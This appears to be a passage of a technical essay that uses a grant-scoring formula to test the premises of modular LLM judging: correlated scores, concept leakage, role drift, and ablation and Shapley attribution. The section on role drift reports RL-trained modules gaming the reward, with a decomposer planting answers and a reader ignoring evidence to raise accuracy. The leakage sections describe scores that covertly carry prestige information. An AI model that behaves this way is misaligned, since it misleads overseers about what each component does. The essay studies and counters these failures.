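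Researchers can also test independence by deliberately changing one aspect of what is scored. In *Inside the Scorer* (2026), a model rewrote exam answers to be worse on one criterion while keeping the others constant. Measurements inside the scoring models could not distinguish grammar from spelling and punctuation, but clearly separated grammar from the relevance of the argument. Some overlap therefore depends on which criteria the developer chooses. The funder could run a similar test by removing a project's only engineer and checking whether the novelty score falls.

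### Three scores that are nearly one

In *Beyond Score Accuracy*, Zhao, Jiao and Xu (2026) examined 3,041 student answers to 50 computer science questions at a Spanish university. Three models had graded each answer on three criteria (coverage and accuracy, justification and reasoning, terminology and clarity) and returned all the scores in one reply. Correlations between pairs of scores ranged from 0.82 to 0.99, similar to those Feuer and colleagues found for Arena-Hard Auto.

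A pairwise correlation shows how well one score predicts another. The variance inflation factor (VIF) shows how well all the other scores together predict it:

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²),

where R² is the share of the variation in one score that the others explain. A score unrelated to the others has a VIF of 1. Qwen's coverage score had a VIF of 44.6, so R² was 1 − 1/44.6, or 0.978. Someone who knew Qwen's other two scores could therefore predict 97.8% of the variation in this one, leaving only 2.2% that was specific to coverage.

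| Score | DeepSeek | Qwen | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage and accuracy | 15.1 | 44.6 | 17.3 |
| Justification and reasoning | 14.1 | 41.1 | 14.6 |
| Terminology and clarity | 3.4 | 4.4 | 7.1 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the scores largely measure one underlying quality. A teacher who saw a low score for reasoning could not safely tell a student to work on reasoning in particular.

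The study cannot show how much of this is a halo effect, because the instructors gave each answer only one grade. Real overlap might be high, since the answers averaged about 540 characters and a student who misses the main concept in such a short answer has little left to reason about. Human scores for separate aspects would help, although they can overlap just as much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) uses one set of chatbot answers in which the human labels for correctness and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.94.

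*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* compares human scores with those of language-model judges by counting how many independent directions are needed to account for 95% of the variation in each set. On health advice in three Indian languages, human scores for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness needed four directions, while the scores from 11 of the 14 judges needed three or fewer. This suggests that the judges separated the aspects less than people did. However, random errors can also add directions, so some of the difference may come from noisier human scores.

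### How many independent signals there are

Overlap also reduces how much the funder gains from having several scores. If k scores vary equally and each pair has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k), the same formula as for repeated runs. The average of m unrelated scores has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent scores:

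m = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority of 100 people. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so the effective number of votes was

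9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18.

The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. If the judges had made their errors independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time, and all nine would have been expected to be wrong together on fewer than one of the 1,000 items. They were all wrong on 51. By a rougher estimate, panels of ten people provided 4.0–5.8 effective votes across three datasets.

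For three signals with correlations of 0.9, the formula gives

3 / (1 + 2 × 0.9) = 3 / 2.8 = 1.07.

The funder's three numbers provide little more independent variation than one would. A fourth signal with the same correlations would raise the figure only to 1.08.

The formula assumes that all pairs have about the same correlation. Kohli checked the result with a method that doesn't need this assumption and got 2.16, which is almost the same. But the formula can mislead when the correlations differ. If feasibility and risk had a correlation of 0.95 (after reversing the risk scale) and novelty were unrelated to both, the formula would give 1.84. A reader couldn't tell from that figure that novelty was fully separate and one of the other two was nearly redundant.

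Kohli's correlations are between the errors of votes on the same question, but correlations between feasibility, novelty and risk scores also include any real relationship between those aspects. An effective number of 1.07 means that three good scores are not three independent reasons to fund a proposal, though each score could still be right.

### Separate calls, models and evidence

Scoring each criterion in a separate call keeps the scores from influencing one another directly. It also removes the effect of the order in which a prompt lists the criteria. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that effect to be significant in 58 of 60 tests. When Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper judges score 125 essays one competency at a time, the median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved.

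The CorrGap results are less encouraging. Li and Chaturvedi normally scored each aspect in a separate call, and still found gaps. They also tried three alternatives: scoring all the aspects together, telling the judge to ignore other aspects, and using their own method, DimCheck. In DimCheck, a model deletes any evidence about other aspects from the judge's written reasoning, and the judge then scores the text again. The table shows the average CorrGap in points.

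| Method | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One aspect per call | 18.3 | 16.1 | 16.4 |
| All aspects together | 18.9 | 15.2 | 20.5 |
| Told to ignore other aspects | 18.6 | 16.3 | 16.1 |
| DimCheck | 16.4 | 14.2 | 13.9 |

Separate calls clearly helped only Qwen, and the instruction to ignore other aspects made almost no difference. DimCheck reduced the gap for all three models, but most of it remained. A separate call still gives the same model the same text, so the model can form the same overall impression each time.

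Using different models might help if their scores differed. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven models scored texts for the same qualities, and a single common factor explained 60% of the variation on average. The scores therefore differed considerably, but this helps only if the models' errors differ too. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of seven model families, the seven judges provided as much information as 1.93 independent votes. Seven judges with the original average correlation would have provided 2.09, so choosing one per family did not make the errors more independent.

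Rao and Callison-Burch tested a larger difference in design by comparing ordinary LLM judges with Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. On Jev's most confident errors, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. The figure was 96.8% when the LLM judges read the whole rubric at once, so separate calls made little difference here either. Human raters disagreed with one another on most of these cases, which may explain some of the shared errors.

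These studies asked different models the same question. The funder would instead have one model score feasibility and another score novelty. An impression that only one model has would then no longer affect both scores, but an impression that both models share still would. Even if the scores were less correlated, the reason might only be that the two models use the scale differently.

Giving each module different evidence does more to make the scores independent, because information a module doesn't receive can't affect its score. FactScore's low CorrGap offers some indirect support, since each check covers one small claim instead of the whole summary. But FactScore also replaces a rating with a count of supported claims, which may partly explain the result. The funder could send the novelty module only the research question and a list of related work, leaving out the applicant's name, university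 and budget. The quality of the applicant's writing could still affect the score, and the module would miss any original idea that appears only in the methods.

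## Whether each module does only its assigned job

The fourth premise is that each module does only its assigned job. Leaving the applicant's university out of the novelty module's input removes one influence on its score, but doesn't ensure that the module uses the rest of the text to judge novelty. The premise can be false even when the scores look accurate. In leakage, a score carries information that its label doesn't cover. In role drift, a module stops doing its assigned job while the whole system keeps or improves its accuracy.

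### Predictions that pass through named scores

Most research on leakage concerns concept bottleneck models, neural networks that have to make their predictions from scores for named concepts. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived this older design and tested it on knee X-rays. One part of the network, g, scores an X-ray x on ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Another part, f, predicts the severity of arthritis from those scores alone:

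ŷ = f(g(x)).

If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, they can correct that score, and f gives a new prediction.

The restriction caused little loss of accuracy. On X-rays, the best bottleneck models had a typical error of 0.418 grades, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. On photographs of 200 bird species, the best bottleneck model misidentified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network.

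Koh and colleagues trained the two parts in three ways. In independent training, f learns from the true concept values. In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's scores. In joint training, both parts learn at once, so training can adjust g's scores to improve f's predictions.

Text versions use language models to supply the scores. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) describes text bottleneck models, in which GPT-4 scores a text on each concept and a linear formula turns the scores into a prediction. These models work almost like the grant system, except that their weights come from labelled examples. Sun and colleagues' own system builds the concept scores into a smaller language model. ChatGPT proposes concepts for each possible answer, another model scores the training texts by their similarity to each concept, and the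 smaller model learns to reproduce those scores. On four datasets, the system's accuracy was within 0.6 percentage points of an ordinary model's.

About 3.5 points of that accuracy came from a step that corrects the training scores. The step sets a concept's score to zero when the concept belongs to a different answer from the text's true one. For example, if ChatGPT lists "strong acting" under positive film reviews, a negative review that praises the acting gets a training score of 0 for strong acting. The network therefore learns a score that partly predicts whether the review is positive. In one of the tests with human raters, the raters saw only the texts that scored highest on a concept, so they were unlikely to notice such cases.

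*Self-supervised Interpretable Concept-based Models for Text Classification* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to predict the concepts directly. One version combines these predictions with a linear formula, but a neural network computes new weights for every text from much richer representations of the concepts. If the grant formula worked this way, novelty could have a weight of 0.3 for one proposal and 0.6 for the next. A reader could redo the sum but couldn't tell whether the applicant's university had affected the weights.

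### How a feasibility score can carry prestige

Suppose that the funder's panel used to favour famous universities. The funder trains its feasibility module jointly with a flexible combining rule, and rewards them for reproducing the panel's past decisions. Leakage can then develop as follows:

1. Two proposals both deserve 0.8 for feasibility, but only one comes from a famous university.
2. The module returns 0.81 for the famous university and 0.79 for the other. Each score is off by only 0.01, so a comparison with expert scores would show an excellent module.
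3. The combining rule learns that 0.81 tends to mean "fund" and 0.79 tends to mean "reject".
4. The report rounds both scores to 0.8, and the applicants get different decisions.

The original grant formula would mostly prevent this, because a difference of 0.02 in feasibility changes S by only 0.01. A flexible rule can give a small difference a much larger effect. It can also use information encoded in several scores together. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of a network that has to distinguish cats from dogs using only the concepts "fur" and "tail", which both animals have. The first part of the network can score fur slightly higher than tail for cats and slightly lower for dogs, and the second part can then tell them apart.

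Leakage also makes corrections unreliable. If a reviewer replaces 0.81 with 0.8, the hidden information disappears, and the decision may change even though the assessment of feasibility hasn't. Havasi and colleagues point out that, for this reason, correcting a concept can make a prediction less accurate.

This can happen without anyone intending it. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bird that has a grey head but not a grey breast. A person asked whether the breast is grey would answer 0. A model might return 0.2 because the head is grey, which gives the next step extra information about the species.

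### Scores that predict too much

If a score carries only its named concept, a system that uses it can't predict better than one given the concept's true value. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) tested this on the knee X-rays, using one concept at a time. Jointly trained models had errors of 0.44–0.50, while models given the true value of the same concept had errors of 0.59–0.80. The score for a single concept therefore also carried a good deal of other information about the severity of the arthritis.

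Joint training can encourage the first part of a network to pass on extra information, but this leakage also occurs without joint training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to give the probability that a handwritten digit was a 4 and the probability that it was a 5. The images included no 4s or 5s, so the correct answers were always "no" and gave no information about whether a digit was odd or even. A second network used the two probabilities to tell odd digits from even ones with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. This was possible because an image that looks a little more like a 4 gets a slightly higher probability of being a 4, so the probabilities carry information about the shape of every digit.

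In another experiment, the right answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent quantities were positive. The network had scores for only two of them. Someone who knew only the signs of those two would have to guess when exactly one was positive, which limits the AUC (the chance that a random "yes" case ranks above a random "no" case) to 0.875. The jointly trained network reached 0.999 because its two scores also carried information about the third quantity.

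The experiments show that an accurate score can carry other information, even when the module has no access to the final decision. They used small networks with simple inputs, and they don't measure how much other information a language model's feasibility score carries.

### Measuring the extra information

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information that the scores add about the outcome beyond the concepts' yes-or-no values:

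I = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

Here y is the outcome, c the yes-or-no values and ĉ the scores, and H measures the remaining uncertainty about y. Suppose the funder's experts call a group of proposals feasible, and the old panel funded only the half from famous universities. Knowing only that a proposal is feasible leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the decision, the same as a coin toss. If the decimals of the feasibility score reveal the university, no uncertainty remains, so the leakage is 1 bit.

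*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a simpler measure, a system's accuracy minus that of the best possible predictor that knows the true concepts. For the handwritten digits, the difference is 69 − 50 = 19 percentage points. The best possible predictor is rarely known outside such artificial cases. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) instead trains two simple classifiers, one on true concept values and one on predicted scores, starting with the concepts least related to the outcome. If the classifier trained on predicted scores performs better, those scores are leaking.

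The funder could run a similar comparison by fitting one rule to experts' scores and another to the modules' scores, then checking which better predicts the old panel's decisions on new proposals. But the experts' scores contain errors too, so the modules' scores could predict better without any leakage if the modules measure feasibility more consistently than the experts do.

A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage as how much more information predicted concepts carry about the outcome than true ones do. An ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.0523 and an energy-based one scored 0.0017. The energy-based model leaked little through its concept scores because it predicted the outcome directly from the image.

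### What yes-or-no scores prevent, and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to let a module pass on only 0 or 1. Three scores with two decimals can form more than a million combinations, while three yes-or-no answers can form only eight. In the grant example, 0.81 and 0.79 would both become "feasible", so the combining rule couldn't use the difference to distinguish the universities.

Even when a module answers only yes or no, prestige could wrongly turn a borderline "no" into a "yes", and that one answer might decide the case. Many yes-or-no answers together can also carry a lot of information. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more about handwritten digits than one might expect.

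A yes-or-no answer hides real differences, since a barely feasible proposal and an excellent one get the same answer. In recent image recognition work, this has reduced accuracy only slightly. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared models that pass on probabilities with models that pass on yes-or-no values, and added a new method that also uses yes-or-no values. The table shows how often each identified the image correctly.

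| Images | Probabilities | Yes or no | Park's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 67.5% | 67.3% | 72.4% |
| 10 everyday categories | 69.6% | 68.8% | 71.5% |
| 100 everyday categories | 39.3% | 38.0% | 40.0% |

For birds, the gap between the first two columns is smaller than the variation between training runs. Park's method learns which concepts tend to occur together, such as a black crown and a black throat, so correcting one concept also updates the others. The method recovered more accuracy than was lost by using yes-or-no values.

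In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), yes-or-no models also started with much lower accuracy than the paper's own models and improved slowly when people corrected only a few concepts. The paper's own models keep graded scores, but their training penalises extra information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) has a related remedy, in which the network also learns to predict each internal representation from its concept alone. This discourages the representation from containing anything else.

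Independent training avoids the problem in the combining rule, which learns from true concept values and so never learns to use extra information hidden in the scores. Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that this may be the only one of the three training methods that works as intended. To use it, the funder would fit the weights to experts' scores and only then apply them to the modules' scores.

Havasi and colleagues instead give the extra information a channel of its own. Besides the named concepts, their network learns some unnamed ones, and its developers can choose whether to use them. They also estimate how complete the named concepts are:

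C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x),

the information that the concepts c carry about the outcome y, divided by the information that the concepts and the full input x carry together. If C is 0.7 for the grant system, the three named signals hold 70% of the relevant information in a proposal. The funder would then know that it had left something important out of its criteria. An extra channel doesn't reliably keep the other scores clean, though. When Mahinpei and colleagues added an unnamed score to a network with graded scores, the named ones still leaked.

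*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model that uses only those concepts will often be inaccurate. It argues that some leakage can be benign if the model still responds properly to corrections. To keep the model responsive, the paper proposes training it to predict well when people have supplied all the concept values.

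Espinosa Zarlenga also points out that even without leakage, a model's concepts can't fully explain its outcomes if they are incomplete. This is a good argument when people use a system mainly to get accurate predictions, but it is much weaker for a funder, which owes applicants its reasons. If something other than feasibility, novelty and risk decides who gets money, the funder should add it as a fourth signal or leave it out of the decision.

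### Modules that take over another module's work

A score that leaks may still do its own job well. In *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026) studied modules that stop doing their assigned jobs. They trained two systems by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earn a reward. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was right.

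The first system answered questions that require several facts. A decomposer received the question and some passages and had to split the question into simpler ones. A solver answered these in order. Under its prompt, the decomposer was not supposed to copy answers from the passages into its sub-questions. For example, it was supposed to write "What is the population of #1?", where #1 stands for the solver's previous answer, instead of "What is the population of Nepal?"

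The share of sub-questions that contained an answer rose from 14% before training to 60% after it. Most of the rise came in a single round of training, when the share tripled. In one example, the question was which other county borders the county where Imperial is located. The decomposer's first sub-question was where Imperial, Texas is, but its next two already named Pecos County. The solver's first answer no longer mattered, and having the solver answer each sub-question in a separate context wouldn't have helped.

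Final accuracy rose from about 24% to 55%, so the system appeared to have learned a lot. But when Cao and colleagues used a penalty to keep the decomposer to its role, accuracy reached only 29.7%. With the penalty, an average of 86% of the apparent gain disappeared, with a spread of 19 percentage points across three training runs.

The second system used Wikipedia to answer yes-or-no questions. One module wrote a search query, a fixed search program found a passage, and a reader module answered from it. To test whether the reader used the passage, Cao and colleagues changed facts in it. For a question about whether Mount Tamalpais and Mount Diablo are in the same state, they changed Mount Diablo's location from California to Nevada. A reader that follows the passage should change its answer from yes to no.

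At the start of reinforcement learning, the reader followed the changed evidence 86% of the time. By the end, this had fallen to 54%, close to the 50.6% that a reader ignoring the passages would score. The paper's summary of results gives 58.9% rather than 54%, which is still close to chance. When the passage was unrelated, the trained reader still answered correctly 18.7% of the time, compared with 3.0% for a reader held to its role.

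Cao and colleagues argue that the designer decides which source the reader should rely on, so it should have used the altered passages even though Mount Diablo really is in California. A developer adds a search step for cases in which the model's memory is out of date or missing, and a reader that relies on memory will fail in those cases.

### The Role Anchor penalty

Cao and colleagues call their penalty Role Anchor. It compares a module's behaviour under its role prompt with its behaviour under a neutral prompt that leaves out some or all of the role instructions. For each possible next token v after the text so far, h, they calculate

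u(h, v) = log p(v | h, role prompt) − log p(v | h, neutral prompt).

If the role prompt raises the probability of "#1" from 0.3 to 0.6, u is log 2, or 0.69. If it lowers the probability of "Nepal" from 0.4 to 0.1, u is −1.39. The method then subtracts the average u over the most probable tokens, because adding the same amount to every u wouldn't change which tokens the role prompt favours. With only these two tokens, the results are 1.04 and −1.04.

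A frozen copy of the module from before reinforcement learning provides the reference values. The penalty is the average squared difference between the current values, ū, and the reference values:

L = average of (ū(now) − ū(reference))².

Suppose that after training the role prompt no longer makes any difference, so both current values are 0. The penalty is then (1.04² + 1.04²)/2 = 1.08. Training maximises

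expected reward − λ × (sum of the modules' penalties),

where λ sets how strongly the penalty counts. The module can still improve at its task, as long as the role prompt keeps pushing its output in the same directions and about as strongly as before.

| System | Final accuracy | Adherence to the role |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposer, reward only | 55.0% | 59.6% of sub-questions contained an answer |
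| Decomposer, Role Anchor | 29.7% | 14.3% of sub-questions contained an answer |
| Reader, reward only | 44.7% | Followed changed evidence 58.9% of the time |
| Reader, Role Anchor | 38.0% | Followed changed evidence 86.9% of the time |

The reader's accuracy fell by 6.7 percentage points and the decomposer's by 25.3. The decomposer's drop was probably larger because the solver was a very small model, which Cao and colleagues chose partly to increase the pressure on the decomposer. The solver could copy a planted answer but often couldn't find one itself, so there was little to gain from sub-questions without planted answers.

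Role preservation doesn't always reduce accuracy. In a separate comparison of penalty strengths, a weak penalty raised the reader's accuracy from 34% to 41% and its adherence to the evidence from 75% to 90%. At the penalty strength used in the main experiment, the decomposer reached 35% accuracy in this comparison but 29.7% in the main results, so the 86% figure is a rough estimate. That figure would also be too high if the penalty blocked some legitimate learning along with the planted answers. Cao and colleagues found that the penalty kept changes to the module away from the direction associated with drift, but it could still have blocked legitimate learning.

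The penalty preserves the original behaviour, including its faults. The decomposer put answers in 14% of its sub-questions before training and continued to do so under Role Anchor.

### Systems that are only prompted and systems tuned as a whole

Training caused the drift in these experiments. That cause is absent if a funder writes a prompt for each module, chooses the formula by hand and never adjusts either to fit past decisions. The formula also hasn't been trained to use information hidden in the scores. Prestige can still bias the feasibility score, but the funder can check the score for that bias.

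However, a role prompt alone doesn't guarantee that a module keeps to its role. Before any training, the decomposer put answers in 13% of its sub-questions with the role prompt and 21% with the neutral one, and the reader followed changed evidence 66% of the time with its role prompt and 58% without it. These were small models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, from a family released in 2024, and current models may follow such instructions much better. The study doesn't show how often larger models depart from their roles, with or without training.

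Choosing prompts by their final results can also push a module away from its assigned job, even if nobody trains a model. Suppose the funder tries 50 versions of its feasibility prompt and keeps the one that best reproduces the old panel's decisions. That prompt may work best because it makes the module sensitive to prestige. Software such as DSPy automates this kind of search. Cao and colleagues point out that such tools optimize the final result without checking whether each module still does its job, though they didn't test whether this causes modules to drift. Role Anchor can't help here because it needs access to token probabilities and trainable weights. For the same reason, it can't be used on models that a developer can reach only through a company's interface.

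A module is most likely to do something other than its assigned job when a developer tunes the whole system to improve its final decisions. With novelty at 0.5 and risk at 0.6, a proposal needs a feasibility score of at least 0.74 to pass. A feasibility module trained to reproduce the panel's decisions could learn to give 0.8 to every proposal the panel would approve and 0.6 to every other. The system would become more accurate and its arithmetic would still be correct, but the "feasibility" score would represent the panel's likely decision instead of the proposal's feasibility.

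The funder can't detect this from the system's accuracy, so it needs a separate test for each module, like the altered passages used to test the reader. The funder could change only the applicant's university, then restore it and replace the budget with one far too small to pay for the project. A module that judges feasibility should change its score only when the budget changes.

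## What removing a signal shows about its contribution

Testing a module with altered inputs shows whether it works, but not how much its score affects the system's decisions. Developers usually find that out through an ablation, which means removing the score and seeing what changes. The fifth premise is that an ablation shows the signal's contribution.

The "contribution" of the novelty score can mean how much the score improves the funder's decisions on average, how it affected the decision about one proposal, or what the model relied on to produce it. Removing the score can help determine the first two, but it can't show what the model relied on.

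### Three ways to remove novelty

The grant formula needs three numbers, so the funder can't simply leave novelty blank. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) notes that most machine-learning models have the same limitation, so anyone who removes an input has to choose what replaces it. For the proposal with scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6, which passed with 0.63, the choice affects the decision:

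| How the funder removes novelty | Calculation | S | Decision | Apparent contribution of novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set it to 0 | 0.40 + 0 + 0.08 | 0.48 | Reject | +0.15 |
| Set it to an average of 0.45 | 0.40 + 0.135 + 0.08 | 0.615 | Fund | +0.015 |
| Drop it and rescale the other weights | (0.40 + 0.08) / 0.7 | 0.69 | Fund | −0.06 |

Novelty therefore helped the proposal a lot, helped it slightly or hurt it, depending on the method. All three results are correct, but they come from different comparisons. Setting novelty to 0 compares the proposal with a completely unoriginal one, and setting it to 0.45 compares it with one of average novelty. Rescaling shows what would have happened if the funder had never scored novelty. It gives a negative contribution because the proposal's novelty score of 0.5 is below its average of 0.69 on the other two criteria.

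The three methods disagree because the threshold is fixed. If the funder instead backed the 20 highest-scoring proposals, all three would produce the same list, because each would rank proposals by 0.5F + 0.2(1 − R).

*Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) lists further options, such as averaging over the values that usually occur alongside the remaining inputs. If proposals with similar feasibility and risk scores have an average novelty of 0.6, this gives an S of 0.66, so novelty appears to have lowered S by 0.03. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, argue that this kind of averaging is the only option consistent with the standard axioms of probability. But when signals overlap heavily, the remaining scores nearly reproduce the missing one, so almost any signal looks unimportant.

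Covert and colleagues show that 26 existing explanation methods differ in three choices: how to remove an input, which behaviour of the model to explain, and how to summarise the effect. A report that novelty "contributed 0.15" is incomplete unless it also states these three choices.

### Leave-one-out and the Shapley value

The simplest summary is leave-one-out, which compares the full system with the system minus one signal. If v(N) is the performance with the full set of signals N, the contribution of signal i is

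v(N) − v(N without i).

The Shapley value, from the mathematics of cooperative games, is a signal's average added contribution over all the orders in which the signals could be added:

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C with i) − v(C) ].

Here n is the number of signals, and the sum covers every set C of signals without i. With three signals, the effect of adding i to no other signals gets a weight of 1/3, the effect of adding it to each one of the others gets 1/6, and the effect of adding it to both gets 1/3. The Shapley values always add up to the difference between using all the signals and using none.

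Leave-one-out and the Shapley value differ most clearly when signals are redundant. Suppose signals A and B each raise accuracy by 10 percentage points alone, and by the same 10 points together. Removing either one leaves accuracy unchanged, so both have a leave-one-out score of 0. The Shapley value is the average gain from adding a signal, taken over every order in which the signals can be added. Whichever of A and B comes first adds 10 points, and the other adds 0. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 5 points.

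Leave-one-out is misleading here, because removing both signals would lose 10 points. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has a similar example in which three agents return the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Leave-one-out gives none of them credit, while the Shapley value gives each a third of the 14 points.

However, the Shapley value doesn't reveal the redundancy. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves this for two identical models, either of which is sufficient. Each gets half the credit, although the system could lose either one without getting worse. The Shapley value also gives 5 points to each signal in two very different situations:

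| Relationship between A and B | A alone | B alone | Both | Leave-one-out, each | Shapley value, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Independent | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Useful only together | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

A funder deciding whether to stop paying for signal B needs the leave-one-out figure, which is 0, 5 or 10. If it wants to divide credit for the whole system, the Shapley value at least gives shares that add up to the total. The results for every combination of signals are more informative than either summary.

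### What signals add on average

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable Memory Decision Controller for LLM Agents Based on Three-Signal Complementarity*, report results for every combination of their three signals. Their controller decides whether a language model should use the notes, or memories, that a search has found for a question. It combines the relevance of the memories, their reliability and the risk of the subject. Relevance is a similarity between embeddings, which are numerical representations of text. Reliability combines embedding similarities with word rules that detect contradictions, and risk depends on the question's category or keywords. None of these signals comes from a language model's judgement, so the experiment tests the logic of ablation, but not whether a language model can score relevance or risk.

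| Signals used | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Any one signal | 58.1% |
| Relevance and reliability | 58.1% |
| Relevance and risk | 58.3% |
| Reliability and risk | 62.7% |
| All three | 61.2% |

Always making the more common choice would also be right 58.1% of the time. Someone who tested each signal alone would conclude that none was useful, but reliability and risk together add 4.6 percentage points. Removing one signal at a time from the full system (leave-one-out) gives contributions of 3.1 points for risk, 2.9 for reliability and −1.5 for relevance. These add up to 4.5, although the full system gains only 3.1, because this method counts the joint benefit of reliability and risk twice. Applying the Shapley formula to the same figures gives about 1.8, 1.7 and −0.5, which add up to 3.1.

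The relevance signal slightly lowers accuracy by either method, but Zhang and colleagues defend it as a safety measure. In 45 cases where the memories had low relevance, adding the signal changed nine decisions from using the memories to abstaining, which raised the abstention rate from 20% to 40%. Such an effect is hard to see in an average over 3,600 cases. But abstaining is better only if the memories would have misled the model, and the nine changed decisions don't show that they would have.

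The accuracy figures are also rough, because Zhang and colleagues inferred the right decision from the outcome. They counted using the memories as right if the model answered safely with them, and rejecting the memories as right if it answered safely without them. A question that the model can answer safely either way therefore has opposite "right" decisions in different records, and a controller that makes the same choice each time is marked wrong in some of them.

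*Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (Xue, 2026) tested trading signals in simulated markets with three assets. An analyst that followed price momentum had an average return of 0.426 (42.6%) over three runs, compared with 0.053 for one that used economic and other news and 0.423 for the full set of analysts. The news analyst's leave-one-out contribution is therefore −0.003 (0.423 − 0.426). Its Shapley value would be 0.025 if the return with no analysts is 0, because the Shapley value also includes what news adds when momentum is missing.

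These analysts were fixed programs rather than language models, and Xue warns that the result doesn't mean news is unimportant in real markets. The benchmark's other ablations show that a component's apparent value depends on how success is measured. Removing the limits on risky positions raised the average return from 0.423 to 0.468, so the limits are harmful if judged by return alone, but the number of rejected orders also rose from 22 to 62.

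### The same agent can help one team and hurt another

In *Toward Expert Investment Teams*, Miyazaki, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) removed agents from a system that uses language models. Specialist agents based on GPT-4o analysed 100 large Japanese companies, and further model calls combined their scores and reports into a portfolio. In one version, the technical analyst received standard indicators calculated from share prices, and the quantitative analyst received financial ratios. In the other, both received mostly raw figures. The other specialists had the same tasks in both versions.

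The researchers measured performance by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by how much the returns vary. With portfolios of 20 stocks, the full team scored 0.84 with prepared indicators and 0.65 with raw figures. The table shows how removing one agent changed those scores.

| Agent removed | Prepared indicators | Raw figures |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | −0.42 | −0.16 |
| Quantitative | +0.23 | +0.38 |
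| Qualitative | +0.27 | +0.22 |
| News | +0.23 | −0.59 |
| Macroeconomic | +0.15 | +0.23 |

With prepared indicators, removing any one specialist agent except the technical analyst improved the team's performance. Miyazaki and colleagues removed only one agent at a time, so their results don't show whether removing all four of these agents would improve it by the sum of the individual gains. If two agents introduce the same error, removing both may help no more than removing one.

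A module's contribution depends on the rest of the system. The news agent had the same task in both versions, but removing it helped one team and badly hurt the other. Miyazaki and colleagues suggest that the news may have compensated for weaker technical information. The model calls that combine the reports can also use the news differently when the other reports change, which a fixed formula would not do.

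All ten changes in the table were statistically significant over 50 trials. But every trial covered the same 27 months of share prices, so the tests mainly rule out random variation in the models' output as the cause. They don't show that the news agent would have the same effect in another period.

### Shapley values as trading weights

In *Market Regime Council for Dynamic Credit Assignment in Multi-Agent LLM Decision Systems*, Pei, Ge and colleagues (2026) use Shapley values both to run a system and to explain it. Three language-model agents build cryptocurrency portfolios, one using prices, one using blockchain activity, and one using economic news and market sentiment. Each agent proposes a portfolio alone, each pair debates to produce another, and all three together produce a seventh. The system calculates Shapley values from the past performance of these seven portfolios and gives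 more weight to agents with higher values.

The average Sharpe ratios over five runs were:

| Agents | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| Market | 1.54 |
| Blockchain | 1.18 |
| Macroeconomic | 0.83 |
| Market and blockchain | 1.34 |
| Market and macroeconomic | 1.10 |
| Blockchain and macroeconomic | 0.98 |
| All three | 1.33 |

The system's own calculation also includes annual returns and gives recent days more weight, but these averages are enough to show how credit is assigned. The Shapley formula gives the market agent 0.70, the blockchain agent 0.46 and the macroeconomic agent 0.17. These are 53%, 35% and 13% of the total, close to the average weights of 50%, 35% and 15% that the system gave the agents after the first 100 days.

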